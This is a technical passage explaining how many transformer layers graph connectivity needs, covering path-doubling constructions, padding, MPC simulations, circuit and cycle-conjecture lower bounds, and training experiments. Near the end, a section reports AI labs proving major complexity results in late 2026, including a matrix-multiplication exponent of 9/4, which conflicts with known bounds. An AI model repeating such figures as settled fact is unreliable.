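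The first layer counts the n² matrix tokens. One head gives equal weight to all N tokens, with a value of 1 at the first token and 0 elsewhere, and returns 1/N. A second head, with a value of 1 at every matrix token, returns n²/N. The network represents a number z by the direction of the vector (z, 1, −z, −1), regardless of its length, so n²/N and 1/N together represent n² without division. Other heads obtain n, the start vertex and the target vertex in the same way.

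Layers 2 to 16 calculate the coordinates by division with remainder. To divide its position by n, a token finds the nearest multiple of n at or before that position and copies the quotient from there. It gets the remainder by counting the tokens between that multiple and itself. One division takes seven layers, including one that clears the intermediate results. A matrix token needs one division, and a padding token, which has three coordinates, needs two. Layer 17 then computes the starting table, B₀.

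### Two layers for each doubling

In the first layer of the repeated block, the padding token for (i, k, j) uses two attention heads. One attends to the matrix token at (i, k) and the other to the one at (k, j), and each copies that token's bit. The feedforward network then sets the padding token's bit to 1 if both copied bits are 1.

In the second layer, the matrix token for (i, j) attends to the padding tokens whose first and last coordinates are i and j. There are n of these, one for each possible midpoint k, and they receive equal attention, so the head returns the mean of their bits. This mean is 0 if there is no midpoint and at least 1/n if there is one. The feedforward network compares it with 1/(2n) and writes the new bit.

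In the graph with eleven vertices, the third pass through the block finds the eight-hop path from 1 to 9. The padding token for (1, 5, 9) reads a 1 from both matrix tokens (1, 5) and (5, 9), so it stores a 1. The other ten padding tokens for the pair (1, 9) store a 0. The matrix token (1, 9) therefore receives a mean of 1/11, which is above the threshold of 1/22, and changes its bit from 0 to 1. Because a layer can only add to a token's vector, it overwrites a bit by adding the difference between the new value and the old one.

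After the last pass, the final token queries for the matrix token whose coordinates are the start and target, and outputs that token's bit. For this graph, the whole computation takes 26 layers and 1,331 padding tokens.

These lookups work because two numbers stored as directions, with their vectors scaled to length 1, have a dot product of 1 only if they are equal. But unequal numbers can have a dot product very close to 1. For 127 and 128, it is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. Ordinary 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a computer using them would round this dot product to 1 and could not distinguish the two vertices. Merrill and Sabharwal allow more bits as the input grows, and use an idealised form of attention that puts all its weight on the best match, however small the difference in scores. Smooth attention would have to multiply the scores by a factor that grows at least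 as fast as n⁴.

In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved that smooth attention can exactly reproduce idealised attention using on the order of log N bits of precision, if its sharpness may depend on the input length. It is unclear whether a single set of weights can do this for all lengths.

### From layers to vertices

The construction needs 17 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 layers, so a transformer of depth d can run it if

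18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ d.

A transformer with 32 layers, the depth of OLMo 7B, has room for seven passes, enough for 2⁷ = 128 vertices. One with 80 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 70B, has room for 31 passes, enough for 2³¹ vertices, or about 2.1 billion. These figures assume suitable weights, which the trained OLMo and Llama models may not have.

Merrill and Sabharwal give both figures in their introduction, but the formula in their corollary, n ≤ 2^((d−20)/2), gives only half as many vertices: 64 for 32 layers and about 1.07 billion for 80. To remove the rounding, they replace ⌈log₂ n⌉ with the upper bound 1 + log₂ n. When n is a power of two, log₂ n is already a whole number, so this adds an unnecessary pass, which halves the number of vertices allowed at a given depth. The corollary is correct but conservative, and the larger figures follow directly from the theorem.

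Doubling the number of vertices adds only two layers, but every graph needs the 18 layers outside the block, so even a graph with two vertices takes 20. Many of those 18 layers are needed because the construction uses the same weights for every graph size. If the position embeddings already contained the coordinates, the first 16 layers would be unnecessary, and 32 layers would leave room for 15 passes, enough for 32,768 vertices. The embeddings would then have to be different for each n. Merrill and Sabharwal describe a similar reduction in layers for regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. For these languages, each doubling of the input length takes eight layers with one set of weights for all lengths and four with separate weights for each length.

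### Two million padding tokens

For 128 vertices, the construction needs 128³ = 2,097,152 padding tokens besides the 16,384 tokens of the matrix. In each layer, an attention head that compares all pairs of tokens would compute about 4.5 trillion scores. For 2³¹ vertices, the construction would need about 10²⁸ padding tokens, so the figure for 80 layers reflects only the limit set by depth. An input of a million tokens can hold a graph of at most 99 vertices, which needs 32 layers. Adding layers would not make larger graphs possible unless the input could also be longer.

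The construction also uses both causal and unmasked attention heads, while most language models have only causal ones. The division step uses causal heads because a token has to find the nearest multiple before its own position. The matrix tokens need unmasked heads because they collect results from padding tokens that come later in the input.

More padding can solve this problem too. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) add one stretch of blank tokens per layer, each as long as the original input. In every layer, each stretch reads only from the stretch before it, which lies entirely to its left, so a causal head can see all of it. The depth stays the same, but the number of tokens is multiplied by about the number of layers. For 128 vertices and 32 layers, this adds roughly 68 million tokens.

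### Which other graph problems need the same depth

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues used their improved simulation to sort graph problems into classes. They call problems "parallelizable" if they are complete for L and can be translated to and from connectivity in a constant number of MPC rounds. These problems include finding cycles, minimum cuts and minimum spanning forests, testing whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without edges crossing, and testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices can be split into two groups so that every edge runs between the groups.

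Testing whether a graph is bipartite is an example of such a translation. We add a copy v′ of every vertex v, and replace each edge between u and v with two edges, one between u and v′ and one between u′ and v. Every hop then switches between originals and copies, so a path from v to v′ corresponds to a closed walk with an odd number of hops in the original graph. Such a walk exists only if the graph is not bipartite. After computing the connected components once, we only need to check whether any vertex is in the same component as its copy.

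The "search" class consists of problems that are complete for NL and equivalent to finding shortest paths. It includes directed reachability, the diameter, and strong connectivity (whether every vertex of a directed graph can reach every other). Finding shortest paths is in this harder class even for undirected graphs, whose connectivity is in the easier one, because a question about distance can make an undirected edge act like a directed one. We arrange n + 1 copies of a directed graph's vertices in rows, and join u in one row to v in the next with an undirected edge if the graph has an edge from u to v or if u = v. Getting from the first row to the last in exactly n hops requires moving forward every time, so the distance from the start vertex in the first row to the target in the last is n exactly when the directed graph has a path from the start to the target.

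The table shows the transformer size that the theorems guarantee for each class. N is the number of vertices and edges, up to a constant factor.

| Problems | Depth | Width | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: counting vertices or edges, checking for an edge, finding a vertex's degree | 1 | O(log N) | none |
| Connectivity | O(log N) | O(N^ε) for any ε > 0 | none |
| All parallelizable problems, with padding | O(log N) | O(N^ε) for any ε > 0 | almost N⁴ |
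| All parallelizable problems, without padding | O(log N) | O(N^ε) for any ε > 1/2 | none |
| Search problems | O(log N) | O(N^ε) for any ε > 1/2 | none |

The padding for the parallelizable problems can reach almost 10¹² tokens for N = 1,000, because the translations between problems can use a total memory of about N⁴ words.

The theorem for shortest paths needs no padding tokens, but its width has to be larger than √N. For a million tokens, √N is 1,000, so the width could be realistic if the hidden constants were small. The proof starts from the fact that circuits with two-input gates and a depth of order (log N)² can solve every problem in NL, and it doesn't use path doubling. The value of a gate depends on at most N^c gates c log₂ N levels below it, because each level at most doubles their number. A machine with enough memory for these gates can evaluate all c log₂ N levels in one round,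 so the number of rounds is of order log N. The known MPC protocol of this type needs machines with more than √N words of memory.

In 2024, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues said it was unknown whether padding could replace this extra width. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that it can for directed reachability, with a construction that uses constant width and n³ padding tokens. In their paper on padding, they proved that padded transformers of logarithmic depth solve exactly the problems in TC1, which includes all of NL and therefore the yes-or-no versions of all the search problems. It is still unknown whether a small width is enough without padding.

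Some problems beyond simple retrieval can be solved with less than logarithmic depth. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues showed that a transformer with width O(N^ε) can count the triangles in a graph with depth O(log log N). The transformer needs padding tokens only if the graph has dense parts.

### The trained models of 2024

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues also ran GraphQA experiments on tasks other than connectivity. They tested the transformers with 60 million parameters and T5, an older language model with 11 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

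| Task | 60M, 1,000 examples | 60M, 100,000 examples | T5, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 92.9 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
| Shortest path | 57.4 | 97.1 | 92.8 |
| Degree of a vertex | 31.6 | 91.7 | 68.8 |
| Counting triangles | 33.4 | 40.5 | 26.0 |

The connectivity scores are less impressive than they look. One of the graph neural networks scored 83.8% with both amounts of training data, which suggests it had only learned to give the more common answer. The graphs are also random and have only short cycles, so they are very different from the long chains where depth matters most.

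On shortest paths, the best graph network reached 72.6% with 100,000 examples. In the figures Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues report, the small transformer did better than T5 once it had enough examples, so it had lacked training data. This contradicts their interpretation of the results. They took T5's success as a sign that the task requires a very large number of parameters, as their theory of search problems would suggest. General language models, prompted without any special training, reached at most 40.4% on shortest paths and 84.9% on connectivity, but they were much weaker than today's models.

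The tasks also ranked differently by difficulty in training than in theory. One layer is enough to find the degree of a vertex, yet with 1,000 examples the small transformer did far worse at this than at connectivity. Counting triangles also needs less depth than connectivity in theory, but all three models did far worse at it than at connectivity.

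## Why fewer layers are believed not to be enough

The constructions prove that a depth of order log D is enough to find the connected components of a graph. Two arguments suggest that a much smaller depth is insufficient. The first, from circuit complexity, implies that no fixed number of layers can handle graphs of every size. The second, from massively parallel computation, implies that logarithmic depth is necessary, but only for transformers of limited width. Both depend on conjectures that complexity theorists widely believe but have not proved.

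### No fixed number of layers

The circuit argument has three premises:

- A transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial size and numbers of about log N bits can solve only problems in TC0.
- Undirected connectivity is complete for L, and directed connectivity is complete for NL.
- TC0 differs from L and from NL.

If such a transformer solved connectivity on graphs of every size, connectivity would be in TC0 by the first premise. Because connectivity is complete for L or NL, every other problem in that class would then be in TC0 too, which contradicts the third premise. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues give this proof for undirected graphs.

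The first premise holds because a layer does only arithmetic on short numbers. It multiplies queries by keys, takes exponentials, sums at most N terms and divides. Threshold circuits can do each of these in a constant number of levels, so d layers become a circuit whose depth is a constant times d. This argument requires ordinary feedforward networks. An arbitrary function of a wide vector may have no small circuit, so the argument doesn't cover the model of Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, which allows such functions.

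The third premise is weakest, and therefore safest, for directed graphs. NC1 is contained in L, and L in NL, so a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would also show that TC0 differs from L, and a proof that TC0 differs from L would also show that it differs from NL.

The argument implies that, for every fixed depth, a transformer fails on graphs beyond some size, whatever polynomial width or padding it has. It does not establish what that size is or how fast the depth must grow. A transformer with depth of order log log N would turn into a circuit of the same order of depth, which is not constant, so there would be no contradiction. For a million tokens, log₂ N is about 20 and log₂ log₂ N is about 4.

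Bechler-Speicher and colleagues state a stronger result for their closed-walk problem: if TC0 differs from NC1, the depth must be at least of order log k. But their proof shows only that the depth must grow. The proof represents a series of permutations of five objects as a graph with k columns of five vertices each, where the edges between each pair of neighbouring columns encode one permutation. An extra edge joins a vertex s in the first column to a vertex t in the last. For odd k, a closed walk of k hops exists exactly when the permutations take s to t. This permutation problem is complete for NC1, so solving it in constant depth would put NC1 inside TC0.

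Threshold circuits can solve every problem in NC1 with slightly less than logarithmic depth. We can cut an NC1 circuit of depth log k into slices of log log k levels. Each gate at the top of a slice depends on at most log k values at the bottom, because each gate has at most two inputs. These values have at most k combinations, so a table with k rows can compute the top gate, and the table needs only two levels of gates with unlimited inputs. Replacing every slice this way reduces the depth to order log k / log log k. The hardness of NC1 alone therefore cannot give a bound of order log k.

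### How a cluster imitates an attention layer

The argument that gives a full logarithmic bound reverses the simulation used for the constructions. Sanford and colleagues proved that MPC machines can simulate a transformer. Suppose the transformer has N tokens, depth d, width m and H heads per layer, with mH = O(N^δ) for some δ < 1. Then, for any δ′ between δ and 1, O(N²) machines with about N^δ′ words of memory each can compute its output in O(d/(δ′ − δ)) rounds.

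The protocol uses three kinds of machine. A token machine holds the vector of one token and computes its queries, keys and values. An inner-product machine handles one pair of tokens (i, j) and multiplies i's query by j's key. Propagation machines carry data between the token machines and the inner-product machines.

Propagation machines are needed because a machine's memory limits how much it can send or receive in one round. Token i's query has to reach N inner-product machines, but its token machine can send only S words per round. The propagation machines therefore form trees in which each machine passes the data to b = ⌊S/(4mH)⌋ others. Each token has one tree for its queries and another for its keys and values.

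If there are a million tokens, mH = 100 and S = 40,000, then b = 100. The token machine sends its query to 100 propagation machines, which pass it to 10,000 more, which pass it to the million inner-product machines, so the query arrives in three steps. The keys and values arrive through the other trees at the same time, and machine (i, j) can then compute the unnormalised attention weight exp(qᵢ · kⱼ).

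The results return through the query tree. Each inner-product machine sends up its weight Z and the value A of token j. A propagation machine that receives weights Z₁, …, Z_b and averages A₁, …, A_b combines them into

Z = Z₁ + … + Z_b and A = (Z₁A₁ + … + Z_bA_b) / Z.

For example, an average of 0.2 with weight 3 and an average of 1.0 with weight 1 combine into an average of 0.4 with weight 4. At the top of the tree, the token machine has exactly the average that the attention head would have computed, and it then applies the feedforward network. If a mask prevents token i from attending to token j, that pair has weight zero.

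A tree with h steps takes 2h + 3 rounds per layer, including the rounds that distribute the input and collect the output. The example takes nine rounds per layer, or 720 for a transformer with 80 layers. The protocol needs about 10¹² machines, nearly all for inner products. If S and mH grow as fixed powers of N, b also grows as a power of N and h stays constant. The number of rounds is then proportional to the number of layers.

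The weights can be far too large to write in log N bits, so the machines store their logarithms. Rounding errors can grow by a factor of up to 8b at each step on the way up. In the example, they can grow by a factor of up to 800³, or about 5 × 10⁸, over three steps, and 29 extra bits per number compensate for this growth. In general, a constant multiple of log N bits is enough.

### One cycle or two

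The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture concerns a graph that is either one cycle of n vertices or two separate cycles of n/2 vertices each. The conjecture is that any MPC protocol with polynomially many machines and n^δ words of memory per machine, where δ < 1, needs Ω(log n) rounds to tell which it is.

The two graphs are locally identical. Every vertex has two neighbours, and the part of the graph within fewer than n/4 hops of any vertex is a simple path. A protocol therefore has to combine information from far around the cycle, and no single machine can hold all of that information. Path doubling does this in about log₂ n rounds, and nobody has found a faster method.

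The problem is hard because the edges come in no useful order. Suppose instead that the vertices formed two rows, that we knew each vertex's column, and that the two edges between each pair of neighbouring columns, including the last and the first, either ran straight or crossed. The graph would then be two cycles if the number of crossings were even, and one cycle if it were odd. An attention head could count the crossings by averaging, so a fixed number of layers would be enough. In the general problem, finding a vertex's column is as hard as following the cycle.

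To apply the conjecture, Sanford and colleagues suppose that a transformer with d layers decides whether a graph is connected, for every graph with up to about N edges and components of diameter at most D. To solve a cycle problem with n vertices, where n is about D/2, an MPC protocol makes enough copies of the unknown graph to fill the transformer's input. It picks one vertex u and connects the copy of u in the first graph to the copy of u in every other graph. The combined graph is connected if the original is a single cycle, but not if the original is two cycles, because the cycle without u remains separate in every copy.

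With D = 100 and room for 1,000 edges, the protocol could make 19 copies of a graph with 50 vertices and add 18 connecting edges, for a total of 968 edges. If the original graph is one cycle, the longest distance in the combined graph is 25 + 1 + 1 + 25 = 52 hops, within the permitted 100. The protocol can build the combined graph in a constant number of rounds and then simulate the transformer in a number of rounds proportional to d. If the conjecture is true, d must be at least on the order of log n, and hence log D.

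The proof requires mH to be at most of order D^(1−ε), for a constant ε between 0 and 1, so that each machine needs less memory than the cycle takes up. It also requires D to be at least N^ε, because the simulation uses about N² machines and the conjecture applies only if that number is polynomial in the length of the cycle.

### Which transformers and graphs the bound covers

The lower bound on depth assumes limited width, and a real model can exceed that limit on graphs of ordinary size. Llama 3.1 70B keeps 8,192 numbers per token, while the edge list of a cycle with 1,000 vertices has only 2,000 entries, so one token could hold the whole graph and the bound would not apply. The bound describes what happens as graphs grow and the width stays well below the diameter. The constant in front of log D is also unknown, so the bound does not give a minimum number of layers for any particular graph.

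This proof gives no lower bound when the diameter D is smaller than every fixed power of N, such as (log N)², as it is in many random graphs. The constructions still use only O(log D) layers for these graphs, but the proof doesn't rule out using fewer.

Precision matters because a number with enough bits could encode the whole graph, which would make a limit on width meaningless. The simulation treats a number of about log N bits as a single word. If numbers had log N times as many bits, each would take log N words, which grows more slowly than any positive power of N and would hardly affect the result. Unlike the circuit argument, this one allows arbitrary functions of a single token, because an MPC machine may compute any function of its memory.

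Padding makes little difference either. With N^(1+α) tokens in total, the number of rounds grows by a factor of 1 + α, and the number of machines remains polynomial. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, which pads n² tokens to about n³, α is about 1/2. That construction has constant width, so its depth cannot be reduced below logarithmic if the conjecture is true. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues extend the bound, with polynomial padding, to all the problems they call parallelizable, such as testing whether a graph is bipartite. The bound also applies to directed reachability, which includes undirected connectivity as a special case.

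Both arguments assume that the transformer answers correctly on every graph. A model that makes some mistakes might need fewer layers, and many graphs contain shortcuts that make the question easy. In the cycle problem, however, typical cases are about as hard as the worst ones, because a protocol can turn any given cycle into a typical one by renumbering the vertices at random and shuffling the edges. Suppose a shallow transformer gave the right answer for 60% of randomly numbered graphs, half of them single cycles and half pairs. A protocol could run it on many random renumberings of the same graph and use how often it answered "one cycle" to tell the two cases apart with high probability. If the conjecture also holds for protocols that make random choices, a narrow transformer with too few layers can therefore do little better than guess on long, randomly numbered cycles.

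### Why the cycle conjecture is hard to prove

A proof of the conjecture would answer an old question about circuits. As in the proof for search problems, machines with N^δ words of memory can evaluate δ log₂ N levels of a circuit in a constant number of rounds. A problem in NC1 has circuits of depth c log₂ N, so c/δ such steps evaluate the whole circuit. MPC can therefore solve every problem in NC1 in a constant number of rounds.

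If the cycle problem needs more than a constant number of rounds, it is therefore not in NC1. Since the problem is in L, proving this would separate L from NC1. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) explains the general obstacle, which Tim Roughgarden, Sergei Vassilvitskii and Joshua Wang identified. Proving that some problem solvable in polynomial time (the class P) needs more than a constant number of rounds with polynomially many machines would separate P from NC1.

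The methods that don't rely on a conjecture can prove only a constant lower bound on the number of rounds. One of them expresses every bit in a machine's memory as a polynomial in the input bits. If a machine can receive S bits per round, the degree of the polynomial grows by a factor of at most S in each round. A function of N bits has degree at most N, so the largest lower bound this method can prove is log N / log S rounds. For S = √N, this is two rounds, however large the graph.

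The conjecture is also equivalent to saying that some problem in L requires at least logarithmically many rounds. A faster protocol for telling cycles apart would therefore mean that every problem in L could be solved in fewer than logarithmically many rounds. Because TC0 lies within NC1, the conjecture also implies that TC0 differs from L. The argument for logarithmic depth therefore needs a stronger assumption than the argument that only rules out fixed depth.

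### Bounds that need no conjecture

The bound for a single layer is unconditional. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer needs mH to be at least of order N, up to logarithmic factors, to solve connectivity, find shortest paths or detect cycles. In the proof, two people each know half of the edges. They can compute an attention head's output by exchanging only their partial sums for that head, which takes about m numbers. Connectivity requires them to exchange about N bits, so the partial sums from all the heads must together contain at least that many bits.

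This method stops working at the second layer. Every token now depends on both halves of the input, so the two people have to exchange data about all N tokens, which can be more than the input itself. The method still gives a bound if each token starts with a lot of information. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues apply it to counting triangles, where each token is a row of the adjacency matrix compressed into m numbers of p bits. They show that m·p·H·d must be at least of order n, where n is the number of vertices. This is mainly a limit on capacity, because n narrow tokens cannot carry the n² bits of the matrix. The limit disappears once the width is of order n.

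In 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxin Wu proved the first unconditional lower bound for causally masked transformers with several layers. Their task applies a series of functions, each to the result of the last. For any constant d, a d-layer model needs a width that grows as a power of the input length to apply d functions. The causal mask is essential to this result, since an unmasked transformer can solve the task with exponentially fewer layers. Because the theorem covers only a constant number of layers, it does not show that connectivity needs logarithmic depth.

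A nearly logarithmic lower bound on depth holds without any conjecture if each attention head copies the value of one best-scoring token, with no averaging. If the width and number of heads are constant and the numbers have order log N bits, each vector also has only order log N bits, so a polynomial-size table can represent any function of one or two tokens. Finding the best of N scores takes a constant number of levels of AND and OR gates. A circuit of these gates with depth of order d can therefore simulate a transformer with d layers.

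Whether the two-row graph is connected depends only on whether the number of crossings is odd. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that polynomial-size circuits of AND and OR gates need a depth of order log n / log log n to compute the parity of n bits. The transformer needs at least that many layers, up to a constant factor. The proof doesn't carry over to ordinary attention, which can count the crossings in one layer by averaging.

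### The assumptions in December 2026

AI systems settled many questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Of the manuscripts Fortnow singled out, the closest to graph connectivity is the proof, mentioned earlier, that randomness doesn't let algorithms with logarithmic memory solve more problems (L = RL = BPL). The proof does not settle whether constant-depth threshold circuits can solve every problem that such algorithms can.

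In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, also mentions that the two companies had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to find a satisfying assignment for a logical formula. Neither result settles whether TC0 equals L.

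Another November result, OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, contains a lower bound for deciding whether all the items in a list are different. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, this was the first bound on the size of Boolean circuits for such a problem to grow faster than the length of the list. OpenAI proved the bound for a type of tensor network, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) adds a computer-checked translation from ordinary circuits. This is still far from separating TC0 from L, because a constant-depth circuit can solve the problem by comparing all pairs of items in parallel. A separation would require a proof that, for some problem in L, no constant-depth threshold circuit of any polynomial size is enough.

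Fortnow and Aaronson discuss no result that separates TC0 from NC1, L or NL, or that proves or refutes the cycle conjecture. Any such result would be major news in the field, so these questions were probably still open in early December 2026. However, the companies released so much that a result could have been overlooked. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the new circuit bound in the company's own paper until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

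P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) expected a proof soon that the two differ. Such a proof would not by itself settle the assumptions about transformers, because P could differ from NP even if TC0 equaled L.

The main evidence for the cycle conjecture is that many researchers have looked for a faster algorithm without finding one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis has similar support and also remains unproven. These failed attempts make the cycle conjecture plausible, but they don't rule out a faster algorithm.

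### Why k hops do not need k layers

People often wrongly conclude that a transformer needs k layers to follow k hops. In *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?*, Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2026) claim as a theorem that when k grows with the input, any transformer needs at least on the order of k layers to decide what is reachable in k hops, even if every token can attend to every other.

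Their informal argument is that one layer gives each vertex information only about its direct neighbours, so each further layer extends that information by one hop. This is correct for the first layer. But after that layer, a vertex two hops away also holds information about its own neighbours, and global attention can read from that vertex directly, which makes path doubling possible. For a path with 1,024 vertices (1,023 hops), Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 38 layers.

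The formal proof contains a different mistake. Petersen and colleagues make k + 1 copies of the graph's vertices and let every edge lead from one copy to the next, so that a path of exactly k hops leads from the first copy to the last. They then use the conjecture that connectivity lies outside TC0 to conclude that the depth cannot be constant. From this they infer a depth of order k, although a depth of order log k would also grow without limit. Their construction implies that a depth of order k is unnecessary, since path doubling solves reachability in the layered graph in about log₂ k rounds.

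The claim is true if a mask lets each vertex attend only to its neighbours, because information then travels one hop per layer, as in a message-passing network. Petersen and colleagues tested such a mask on MetaQA, a set of film questions whose answers are up to three hops away in a database of facts. On three-hop questions, a three-layer model with the mask reached 85.4%, while a model with full attention reached 12.9%. However, the full-attention model had no encoding of which vertices were joined. Graphormer, which combines full attention with encodings of the graph's structure, reached 93.3%, slightly more than the best masked model's 92.6%.

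These experiments show that a model benefits from knowing the graph's edges, and that a mask supplies them effectively when answers are at most three hops away. They do not test longer paths, where the same mask would prevent path doubling and make the required depth grow linearly with distance.

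## What width, padding and chain of thought can replace

A model with too few layers for a graph might compensate by using wider vectors, adding tokens, or writing down intermediate results before it answers. How well each works depends largely on how much computation the theory allows inside a single token.

### Width, and the work done inside one token

A fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length, as Merrill and Sabharwal prove with the circuit argument from the previous section. Wider vectors make the circuit larger but no deeper, so the transformer still cannot solve connectivity unless TC0 equals L.

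Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) show in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* that two attention layers can distinguish one cycle from two if the width is proportional to the number of vertices n. Each token starts with its vertex number and its row of the adjacency matrix, which contains exactly two ones, in columns i and j. The first feedforward network computes i + j and i² + j², which together determine the two neighbours. It then writes the vertex and its neighbours into three coordinates reserved for that vertex, out of 3n in total. In the second layer, every token attends equally to all tokens and multiplies the average by n to get the sum. Because no two tokens use the same coordinates, this sum is a complete list of the graph's edges. The last feedforward network uses the list to determine whether the graph is connected.

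A general graph can have about n²/2 edges, too many for a vector of 3n numbers, so Yehudai and colleagues propose a compression method that Ahn, Guha and McGregor published in 2012. A random linear projection shrinks each vertex's row to a length that grows as a power of log n. Each edge counts as positive at one end and negative at the other, so adding the compressed rows of a group of vertices cancels the edges inside the group and leaves those that lead out of it. The last feedforward network can then repeatedly find an edge out of each group and merge the groups that these edges connect.

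The total memory is of order n log³ n. For 1,000 vertices, log³ n is also about 1,000, so the compression saves nothing over the full matrix, but for a million vertices it reduces memory by a factor of about 125 (ignoring constants). The projection occasionally fails, so this argument gives fixed weights that are right on nearly all graphs, but not necessarily on every one. The argument also works only for undirected graphs.

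The two results are compatible because they allow different feedforward networks. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks have a single hidden layer of polynomial size. Yehudai and colleagues count only the attention layers and let the feedforward networks be arbitrarily large, and one of these networks decides connectivity by itself. If that network had polynomial size and a fixed number of layers, the whole transformer would be in TC0. So unless TC0 equals L, the network must either be larger than any polynomial or become deeper as the graph grows.

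A feedforward network of logarithmic depth would be enough, since it could run path doubling on its list of edges, with about n³ units per round. The sequential steps would then happen within one token instead of between tokens. But in an ordinary language model, the feedforward network has only one hidden layer, typically about four times as wide as the token's vector. So although a token in Llama 3.1 70B can hold a cycle of 1,000 vertices, two of the model's layers may still be unable to solve the problem.

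Depth cannot always replace width either. Yehudai and colleagues prove that, to find two vertices with edges in both directions between them when each token is a row of the adjacency matrix, the product of width, bits per number, heads and layers must be at least of order n. The same unconditional bound holds for counting triangles. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a width of √n would therefore require about √n layers, which is far more than log n.

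This limit comes from the encoding. With one token per edge, the token for i→j can look up j→i in a single layer. Even with adjacency rows, one layer is enough if each vertex has at most k edges and the width is of order k log n.

Other problems need even more width at constant depth. In one, the input lists pairs of consecutive edges, and the model has to decide whether the pairs form a single closed tour that uses every edge of the graph once. A tour can have about n² edges, so this amounts to a cycle problem of size n². If the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture holds, the model needs width close to n² or at least logarithmic depth.

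### Depth and width in training

Yehudai and colleagues also trained transformers with about 100,000 parameters each to decide connectivity on graphs of 100 vertices. The models ranged from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. All reached similar accuracy, and the shallow ones ran much faster. This accuracy is little evidence that shallow models can follow long paths unless the graphs contained such paths. For example, a disconnected random graph often has an isolated vertex, which a model can detect without following any path.

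Merrill and Sabharwal's experiment separates the effects of depth and width more clearly, but it tests state tracking rather than connectivity. The input is a sequence of permutations from A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects. At every position, the model must output the combined effect of all the permutations so far, a task that is complete for NC1. The input fixes the order of the steps and each state has only one successor, so the model never has to search for the next edge or track several branches.

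They trained ordinary transformers without loops on 100 million sequences, starting with length 2 and repeatedly doubling it. The effective length n is the last position at which a model still reached 95% accuracy, taking the best of three to eight runs. One series had a fixed width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had six layers and widths w of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. The fitted lines are

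d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93) when depth varies, and

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 (r² = 0.98) when width varies,

where r² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

At six layers and width 512, where the two series meet, both lines give an effective length of about 23. Doubling that length takes about five more layers, while doubling the width adds only about seven positions to it. Reaching 128 positions would take 18 layers at width 512, or a width of about 12 million at six layers.

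The second figure is a very uncertain extrapolation because it is based on only four widths, with effective lengths from about 9 to 30. A power law through the ends of the fitted line, with n proportional to w^0.6, differs from that line by about three positions in between and would put the width needed for 128 positions at about 11,000. Merrill and Sabharwal take the fit as evidence that the required width grows exponentially, but their theorem implies only that, if TC0 differs from NC1, the width must grow faster than any polynomial.

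The result for depth is stronger because it covers seven depths and longer sequences. The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling of length is close to the four layers per doubling in the construction with separate weights for each length. But that construction needs 33 layers for 128 positions, far more than the trained models used. The line cannot hold for very short sequences, since it gives zero layers at about ten positions.

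### Padding adds room and loops add depth

In their paper on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that fixed-depth transformers with polynomial padding solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0, where one simple rule generates the circuits for all input lengths. Earlier work had shown only that such transformers cannot solve problems outside TC0.

The proof describes each problem in TC0 with a logical formula about positions in the input. The formula may use "for some position", "for all positions" and "for most pairs of positions". Each assignment of positions to the variables has one padding token, which stores whether the parts of the formula are true for that assignment. Each level of nesting in the formula takes a fixed number of layers. One round of path doubling can be written as a formula with three variables, i, k and j, so the connectivity construction uses n³ padding tokens.

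More variables would allow each round to join more than two paths. Joining four paths involves five vertices, so it takes n⁵ tokens. Each round then makes the paths four times as long. For 128 vertices, this reduces the rounds from seven to four but increases the padding from 2 million tokens to 34 billion. In general, joining q paths at a time divides the number of rounds by about log₂ q. Polynomial padding requires q to be constant, so the depth remains logarithmic.

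Looping adds the missing depth. For any whole number k ≥ 1, padded transformers looped on the order of (log N)ᵏ times solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, the class solvable by threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth of order (log N)ᵏ. Merrill and Sabharwal's result that logarithmic depth gives exactly TC¹ is the case k = 1.

Connectivity is a crucial step in the proof. Padded transformers with fixed depth can translate any problem in NL into directed connectivity. With logarithmic depth they can also solve connectivity, and therefore every problem in NL. This means the transformer can compute anything that a machine with logarithmic memory can, including the wiring of the circuits in TCᵏ. It then evaluates the circuit level by level, with one pass through the loop per level.

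The union of the classes TCᵏ is NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by a power of log N. Horn-clause satisfiability is complete for P, so these models cannot solve it unless NC equals P.

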